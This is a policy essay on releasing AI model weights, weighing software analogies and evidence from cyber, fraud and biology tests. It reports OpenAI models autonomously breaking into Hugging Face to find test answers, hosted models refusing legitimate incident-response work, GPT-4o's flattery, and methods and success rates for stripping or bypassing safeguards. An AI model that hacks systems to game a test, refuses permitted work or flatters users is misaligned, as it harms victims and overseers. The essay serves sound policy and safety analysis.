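# Software analogies in the debate over releasing AI model weights

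## The release debate and how to test its analogies

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. After training, the developer decides who can have the weights. Some developers offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting customers send requests over the internet. Others release an open-weight model, posting the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

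People in AI policy disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. They often argue by analogy to older software, such as compilers, encryption programs and tools for breaking into computers, or to published descriptions of security flaws. These have circulated for decades, and there is a record of who used them and for what. That record helps in judging weights only to the extent that weights resemble these earlier cases in the respects that affected their use.

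### What a release allows, and why nobody can undo it

People often call these models "open source", but most releases include little besides the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, developers usually withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but lack the materials to rebuild it. The report lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to the release of weights, data and code with no restrictions on use.

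A hospital that holds the weights can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. A software company can fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples, so that it works in a minority language or drafts legal documents. Researchers can examine internals that a hosted model's interface hides. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most people who download one could not have afforded to train it themselves.

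The same access lets a user remove the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can easily disable filters that sit outside it. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, but enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo them in any model, so a developer can at most make removing them laborious. The developer also cannot see this happen, because the model runs on someone else's machines.

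Casper and colleagues illustrate the irreversibility of open release by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can deter casual users by taking a file down, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them. A developer can also publish an improved version but cannot make anyone switch to it. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which releases its own weights, accepts this point. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote, calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a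 closed model later, but nobody can close an open one.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the largest technology companies publicly disagreed over the release of model weights. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, traced the dispute to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. On 24 July, while the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others were the initial signatories, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not sign. Microsoft, which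 hosts the letter, counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

The letter opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. The signatories write that open-source software now supports most of the internet and that the United States faces a similar choice over AI. Much of their case is economic. They argue that open weights make access cheaper, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They acknowledge that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that reliance on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. They also write that open source showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity",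 and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models.

If the precedent holds, it supports only the idea that many outsiders who inspect a thing will find its faults. The claim that defenders need capable models is about access, which a hosted model could also provide, at least to defenders the provider accepts as customers.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thought forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not address the danger, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he argued that safeguards are very difficult to apply to released weights, and that broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gave the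 example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Instead of a ban, he asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter chip controls, and action against companies that train their models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale.

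The two positions are closer than the quarrel suggested. Amodei objects to the view that openness *necessarily* favours defenders, whereas the signatories mostly wrote "can" and "may". Both camps also have money at stake. Cheap open models could send more revenue to the makers of AI hardware, as The Straits Times noted in *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic sells access to hosted models, which led critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks to accuse it of presenting commercial interest as safety. These motives don't settle the factual disagreement over who gains more from a release. Amodei wants tests before release to settle it. Tests can show what a model is able to do, but they are much less useful for predicting how many hospitals will install a fix or how many criminals will take the trouble to learn a new tool. The history of earlier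 software is some of the better evidence on such matters.

Experts were still comparing open models to open-source software in October 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised reporting by MIT Technology Review. By then the debate was about a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which Anthropic described as a major cyberattack risk.

### What makes an analogy hold

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes an argument from analogy as one that starts from known similarities between a source and a target and concludes that the target plausibly shares some further feature of the source. In the letter, the source is open-source software, the target is model weights, the shared feature is openness, and the further feature is security. The conclusion of such an argument is never certain, and counting similarities does little to strengthen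 it, because many of them have no bearing on the further feature.

One analogy that worked comes from pharmacology. In 1934 the researcher Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a chemical structure similar to morphine's, and it made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects as well. Tests on animals and eventually on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. A drug's structure strongly influences its action in the body, so the structural similarity was relevant to his guess.

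In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid drew a weaker analogy, arguing that the other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but a moon and a daily rotation do not make a planet habitable, and Reid knew almost nothing about the conditions that do. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because of that ignorance.

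The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the features shared in an analogy be causally related to the feature we infer, and that the target lack nothing essential to the cause. This is probably too strict for science in general. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, based on twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He was right, even though he had no causal account. But Franklin proposed an experiment to check his prediction, while a developer who releases weights because of a bad analogy cannot take them back. Hesse's rule is therefore safer for release decisions. Applying it means finding out why a precedent turned out as it did, then checking whether the same causes apply to weights.

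### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) drew up a list of candidate causes in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, after OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. They noticed that people on both sides of the debate over that decision had borrowed ideas from computer security, where researchers normally publish the flaws they find, and they asked what makes publication work there. They were studying the offence-defence balance, which is whether a release helps attackers or defenders more.

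How much a release helps attackers depends largely on counterfactual possession, the chance that they would have obtained the same thing without it. They might discover it themselves or hear of it from other attackers. They might also get it from another researcher who publishes soon afterwards, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this should not count in favour of publishing, and that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

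To use a publication, attackers must also read this kind of work, understand it and be able to apply it. The publication may contain everything an attack requires, or the attack may also take money and know-how. Knowledge meant for defence can sometimes help attackers too, as when someone studies a detection system to evade it.

Publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". People with very little skill cannot use it, and people as capable as the researchers who published it would probably have worked it out anyway. The size of the group depends on what the researchers share. If they share an insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had, the group includes even highly skilled people, since almost nobody would have reached it independently. If they share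 a ready-made exploit, meaning code that makes use of a flaw, the group extends to people with hardly any expertise.

On this account, model weights matter most to actors who cannot afford to train a model, which at today's training costs is nearly everyone outside a few companies and states. However, Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk from frontier releases among well-resourced attackers. Attackers without those resources can still use smaller models.

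Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. A public warning is redundant if the danger was obvious. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people will work on a solution because of the release, and whether an effective solution is possible. It may not be if the weakness is fundamental to the system rather than superficial, if the attack escapes detection, or, in a few cases, if the attack would overwhelm any defence. Getting a solution to the people at risk is easy when one company can change its own website's code, but hard when many people must each replace a lock or give up a habit. The severity of the possible harm then amplifies the net effect of the release, whether good or bad.

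Nearly every factor favours publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, automatic updates spread it, and somebody else would quite likely have found the flaw anyway. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and by his own account the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. AI misuse often looks more like the lock problem. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising others by how they sound, which no patch can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

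Their argument is theoretical and relies on examples in which AI imitates people. Much of the worry in 2026 is about models that find and exploit flaws in software, which defenders can often patch. The same framework therefore gives a more favourable result for hacking than for fraud, and probably the least favourable one for pathogens. It also leaves out all benefits unrelated to security, including economic growth and scientific progress, so a poor result counts against release but does not settle the decision.

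### Marginal risk and the trouble with small steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models, which is the extent to which they increase the harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already make possible. An analyst first names the threat and describes the existing risk and defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models increase the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions behind the analysis.

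They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may still be correct, but does not by itself show that open models increase risk. In two trial analyses of their own, they found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new models as well. It was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made the images easy for non-experts to produce and good defences were hard to find.

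The February 2024 finding on vulnerabilities rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the offence-defence balance would not change dramatically as models improved. In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that AI had become very good at hacking, "maybe superhuman". The method still applies, but the 2024 finding needs to be reassessed.

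A more serious objection is that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose each new release raises the risk of some harm by 5 per cent over the release before it. No single increase looks alarming, but after twenty releases the risk is about 2.65 times its starting level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the frog in slowly heating water, and recommends that companies or regulators set a tolerable level of total risk before they measure any increments. Open weights make the problem worse because no release ever leaves circulation. For that reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

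Estimates of marginal risk therefore depend heavily on the baseline, and developers have been vague about theirs. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews their safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Some companies also allow themselves weaker precautions once a competitor has released a similar model with fewer precautions. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* criticises this provision because it could erode standards across the industry. Better defences can also keep marginal risk low while models improve. Marginal risk can still be a good measure, but a figure for it means little without a stated baseline.

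### Five questions for any precedent

From this material come five questions that apply to a compiler or an encryption program as readily as to a set of weights.

1. Would attackers have had it anyway? This is counterfactual possession, and an answer has to name its baseline. When supporters of open weights say that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", a slogan Alexander reports, they are answering this question with a yes.

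2. How much skill does its use need? The less it takes, the more people fall inside the Goldilocks zone. For weights one should count hardware and money along with expertise.

3. Does release produce a defence that reaches those at risk? Here the existence of a solution and its spread go together, because a patch that nobody installs protects nobody.

4. Can the release be traced, narrowed or withdrawn? Shevlane and Dafoe have no separate factor for this. It comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who count the inability to revoke access and the inability to monitor use among the five properties that set open models apart. It also bears on the first question, since weights that nobody can recall become part of what attackers already have when the next release comes up for judgement.

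5. How bad is the worst use? Severity magnifies everything else. A tool whose worst result was an expensive theft is weak evidence about a technology that might help someone start an epidemic, however well the other four answers match.

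## What released weights have been used for so far

Model weights have a much shorter history than compilers or encryption programs, and the evidence about their use is uneven. Government institutes have tested open and hosted models on the same hacking tasks, which shows fairly well how their abilities compare. There is less evidence about what attackers and defenders do with downloaded models, and in biology the evidence is mostly test scores.

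### How far open models trail hosted ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models for hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with hosted models that American companies had released earlier.

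Part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. A technical person with little security training, such as a data analyst, could do eighteen of them. Eight required ten or more years of experience in the field, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

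AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses built in. On one called "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few ranges and a model that stalls may know how to hack but be poor at sustaining a long task.

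Across both kinds of test, AISI put the lag at four to seven months. It had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper to use.

| Test | Hosted model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
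| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so its costs may have differed. An attacker who wanted complete privacy would have to buy or rent hardware. Still, a price of about a dollar for a long automated attack would deter almost nobody.

The study has other limits. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. The test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier than a well-run company network. The open models had caught up with hosted models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI could not predict whether open models would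 repeat those jumps.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to release the weights. On a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the best hosted models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks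 by itself once somebody had given it a way in.

In August Z.AI released GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it six to seven months behind the best hosted models on an index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. The index differs from AISI's tests, so the larger number does not mean the gap had widened. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but CAISI had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

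A lag of about half a year makes counterfactual possession harder to judge. An attacker could already have bought access to a hosted model of equal ability, so the release mainly adds *unsupervised* use. A hosted model's provider can refuse dangerous requests, notice a pattern of abuse and close the account. The American models in the Kimi K3 comparison were tested with their safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best hosted models can fix what they find.

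### Attacks on computer systems

In a blog post on 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. The attackers had combined automated tools built for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to hosted models. The officials did not say how many attackers used each, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to open weights.

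The officials quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also described no new kind of attack. The weaknesses were old ones that organisations should already have fixed, and the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". Compared with a person working by hand, the tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failure and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the officials warned that later versions might be stealthier. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This suggests that cheap models have mainly reduced the skill and labour an attack takes.

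Security companies have seen the same change. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards he called easy to overcome, were enough for many of them. Such a model needs a good harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and keeps it on task. In one case an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, with hardly any further instruction. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database through a website. Loui did not name the model in the remarks Johnson quoted, so the case is good evidence that an attack now takes little skill but weak evidence about open weights. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC had expected most groups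 to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations.

The size of the change is uncertain. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, without a comparable rise in attacks. This was still the official picture on 3 November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. The warning of a marked rise since September came three weeks later. Both statements may be true, because AI-assisted attacks can multiply from a low base while most newly found flaws go unexploited.

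Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and largely favours them, changed tone over the same weeks. In early autumn Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and a month after its release there was little public evidence of much change. Then a run of critical vulnerabilities appeared in widely used software, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) maintained the argument with less confidence. Lambert still expected an expensive and turbulent period of repair rather than a collapse, but was nervous about the prediction and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

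An experiment from the same month suggests what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code some time before the update reaches users, an interval known as the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and colleagues at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 work backwards from the published fixes to the flaws. For about $1,000 in computing, it produced a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it.

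The attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October and took the model 12 to 48 hours each time, the Russian site Linux.org.ru reported in *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). A similar attempt on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on it. Nobody was robbed, and Lambert pointed out that a criminal would still have to set up the page and get victims to visit it.

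### Fraud and sexual images

Fraudsters have less need of a leading model, because even an old and fairly small one can easily write a persuasive email or chat plausibly with a victim. It therefore matters much less here that open models trail hosted ones by months. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) includes social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) among the threats that open release makes worse. That is plausible, but evidence that open models in particular have increased fraud is hard to find. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that in Anthropic's records of misuse of its own models, the use of AI to improve phishing emails had fallen by 8.6 per cent. The firm took this as a sign that attackers had moved on to more ambitious uses, but some of them may have switched to models whose use Anthropic cannot see.

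The evidence against open release is stronger for sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues already judged the marginal risk considerable in February 2024, when open image models were much less capable than they are now. Users can run these models on a home computer without filters, and offenders have used them to make sexual images of children. A person making a fake nude of a classmate needs only a photograph, not a weakness in somebody's system as a hacker does, so the victim has nothing to patch. Websites can remove copies, but the harm starts as soon as other people see the picture.

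Image models also show that a model can do serious damage without being at the frontier. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would miss most of this harm.

### What providers can and cannot see

Providers of hosted models keep records of requests, so they can search for abuse, close accounts and publish reports on what they find. Someone who runs a downloaded model sends the developer nothing, so there is no central log to search. Mishcon de Reya cautioned that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. A count of published cases would therefore make hosted models look more dangerous than open ones even if criminals preferred open ones.

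Investigators can sometimes fill the gap by examining what attackers leave behind, as CrowdStrike does. But several analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly have new software built for each attack, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools.

This limits what anyone can infer from a lack of reported harm. If criminals had used an open model to shut down a national power grid, the public would know about the blackout, even if nobody could identify the model. Lambert's observation that no such attack followed the release of GLM-5.3 is therefore evidence, at least for its first weeks. But the lack of reports is almost no evidence about small thefts or private blackmail. Defensive use also goes uncounted, because a company that checks its own code with a downloaded model has little reason to announce it.

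### Biology: test scores instead of events

The most thorough public test of an open model's biological risk dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier developers for testing only whether the released version refused unsafe requests, since a determined attacker would modify the model. They therefore played the role of an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could not have trained such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further.

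The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its other abilities intact. They then trained it to search the web and answer biology questions, including questions about laboratory instructions in which they had planted errors. They compared the model with OpenAI's "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

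On long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the approximate expert score of 20 per cent. The modified version fell short of experts at correcting faulty laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, on one internal test and lower on the others. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web search. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological ability already available in open models, but did not significantly advance it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed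 that the larger model had not reached High in biology or hacking, even after this training.

Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the malicious training they gave gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what was already available and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and correct answers to them do not prove that the model could help someone grow a virus. OpenAI also had an interest in releasing the model, and it used the results in deciding to do so.

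In the hacking half of the same study, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 security puzzles, but it failed every simulated network attack unless they gave it hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack without hints in one try out of ten. The simulated networks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about open models a year later. AISI warns that its findings on hacking do not carry over to other abilities, so they cannot show how much open models have improved at biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued, even small open models might reach High. They also warned that a series of releases could reach that level without any single large step.

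### How long safeguards last

People can often misuse an open model without modifying it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this with little effort, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The Next Web reached a similar judgement on GLM-5.2 in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

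Z.AI could have stopped some casual misuse by training GLM-5.3 to refuse more firmly, but it could not have made the refusals permanent. Wallace and colleagues used expert methods and a large budget to remove the refusals from gpt-oss. Other people can skip that work once someone shares a modified model, and Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models were already publicly available.

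Researchers are trying to make safeguards last in two main ways. One is to build a model that resists later training towards harmful tasks, as in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024). So far these methods only make an attack harder, in line with the conclusion of Casper and colleagues. The other is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that such filtering builds in safeguards that withstand tampering.

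OpenAI tried a mild form of filtering with gpt-oss, removing some hazardous material and roughly halving its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that reduction, and found no visible loss of biological ability. This does not refute O'Brien and colleagues, because halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it. Filtering is also less effective when a model can search the web and look up some of what it never learned. Web search was one of the reasons gpt-oss improved on the biology tests. Filtering looks even less promising for hacking, since the knowledge overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

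*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that regulators should focus on specific high-risk abilities instead of whole models, because developers lose control on release. This moves the decision to before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights.

### Defenders who needed the weights

The best-documented defensive use of an open model was at Hugging Face, a site many people use to download open-weight models. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded a dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's processing system. The intruder then stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent had run the whole operation. The company's own monitoring, which uses AI to pick out suspicious activity, had detected the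 intrusion.

The staff then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first sent the records to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They estimated that this took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

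At first Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the intruders were OpenAI models looking for the answers to a security test called ExploitGym. Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, both hosted models, had refused to help the investigators. Open weights played no part in the attack but were essential to the investigation as it happened.

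This is strong evidence that open weights help organisations that cannot send sensitive data outside, and weaker evidence for their advantage in avoiding refusals. A provider could solve the problem of refusals without any public release by vetting incident responders in advance and relaxing its safeguards for them. But even a willing provider would have received the attacker's data and the stolen credentials, unless it let the customer run the model in-house. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the providers. It advised organisations to have a model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

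Hugging Face has unusual expertise and plenty of hardware, and it gains when people use open models. In the comments on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a smaller firm could do the same without an expensive server, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small machines at a modest price. Hardware is only part of the problem. Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC officials behind the November warning, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. According to Martin, part of Chismon's reasoning is that autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

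Researchers also need weights for work that a hosted model does not allow. AISI says that some of its Model Transparency team's research depends on them. Wallace and colleagues needed them to find out what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into, although as OpenAI employees they did not need a public release. Epoch AI's experiment had a more immediate benefit. The attack on Firefox relied partly on a previously unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 found itself. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

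Defenders have also found many flaws without public weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview as a hosted model. Fasano and colleagues report that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

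## Compilers and open-source code

Programmers write most software in languages that people can read, such as C or Rust. A processor can run only machine code, a series of numbers that stand for small operations, such as adding two values or jumping to another part of the program. A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into machine code. It checks that the text obeys the rules of the language, reorganises the program to run faster, and writes out a file called a binary. GCC and Clang, two of the most widely used C compilers, are free, and anyone can read and change their source code.

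Compilers matter to the dispute over model weights for two reasons. Criminals use them, yet hardly anyone proposes restricting them, which seems to show that governments should regulate how people use a tool rather than the tool itself. Compilers are also part of open-source software, whose history the signatories of the July 2026 letter invoked.

### Regulating uses instead of tools

A C compiler translates malware in the same way as software for hospitals, banks and aircraft. It cannot distinguish between them, because whether a program that deletes files is a cleaning utility or an act of sabotage depends on whose files they are and whether the owner agreed. A compiler that rejected harmful programs would also have to reject many useful ones. Governments therefore punish people who spread malware and do not restrict compilers. If a language model is the same kind of tool, the law should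 treat it the same way.

Few people make this argument about compilers by name. Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, came closest in November 2023, when the European Union was considering rules for foundation models, the general models that other companies use to build applications. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted, Mensch said that although people can write malware in C, nobody regulates the language, and governments instead ban the malware and strengthen networks. In his view, language models only offer "a higher level of abstraction" than C.

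A month earlier, Mensch had spoken of Mistral's models "almost as a programming language", according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). Mistral had just released its first model without moderation, and it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which its main rivals refused to do. Mensch said the lack of moderation was not a mistake. He held application makers responsible for distributing AI safely, though he thought companies like his should give them tools for adding guardrails.

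Other versions use broader comparisons. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compared models to "a computer, or a pen", and mentioned compilers only as a success of open-source software. Howard, a deep learning researcher, argued that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers and can do no harm until somebody connects it to something. He said the law should therefore govern the connection. He suggested strict rules for high-risk uses such as medicine, a duty to disclose any link between AI and sensitive infrastructure, and better protection for equipment such as DNA printers. In remarks that Willison (2024) reposted in April, Howard compared models to a web browser, a calculator and a word processor. He warned that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for every misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could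 make them.

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argues that legislators should regulate the deployment of models in products, not the release of their weights. It points out that rules on release would barely affect the largest companies, which sell access to their models and publish few of the weights.

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a better reason for looking beyond the model. A phishing email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never processes. A model could therefore reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by not writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and website blocklists.

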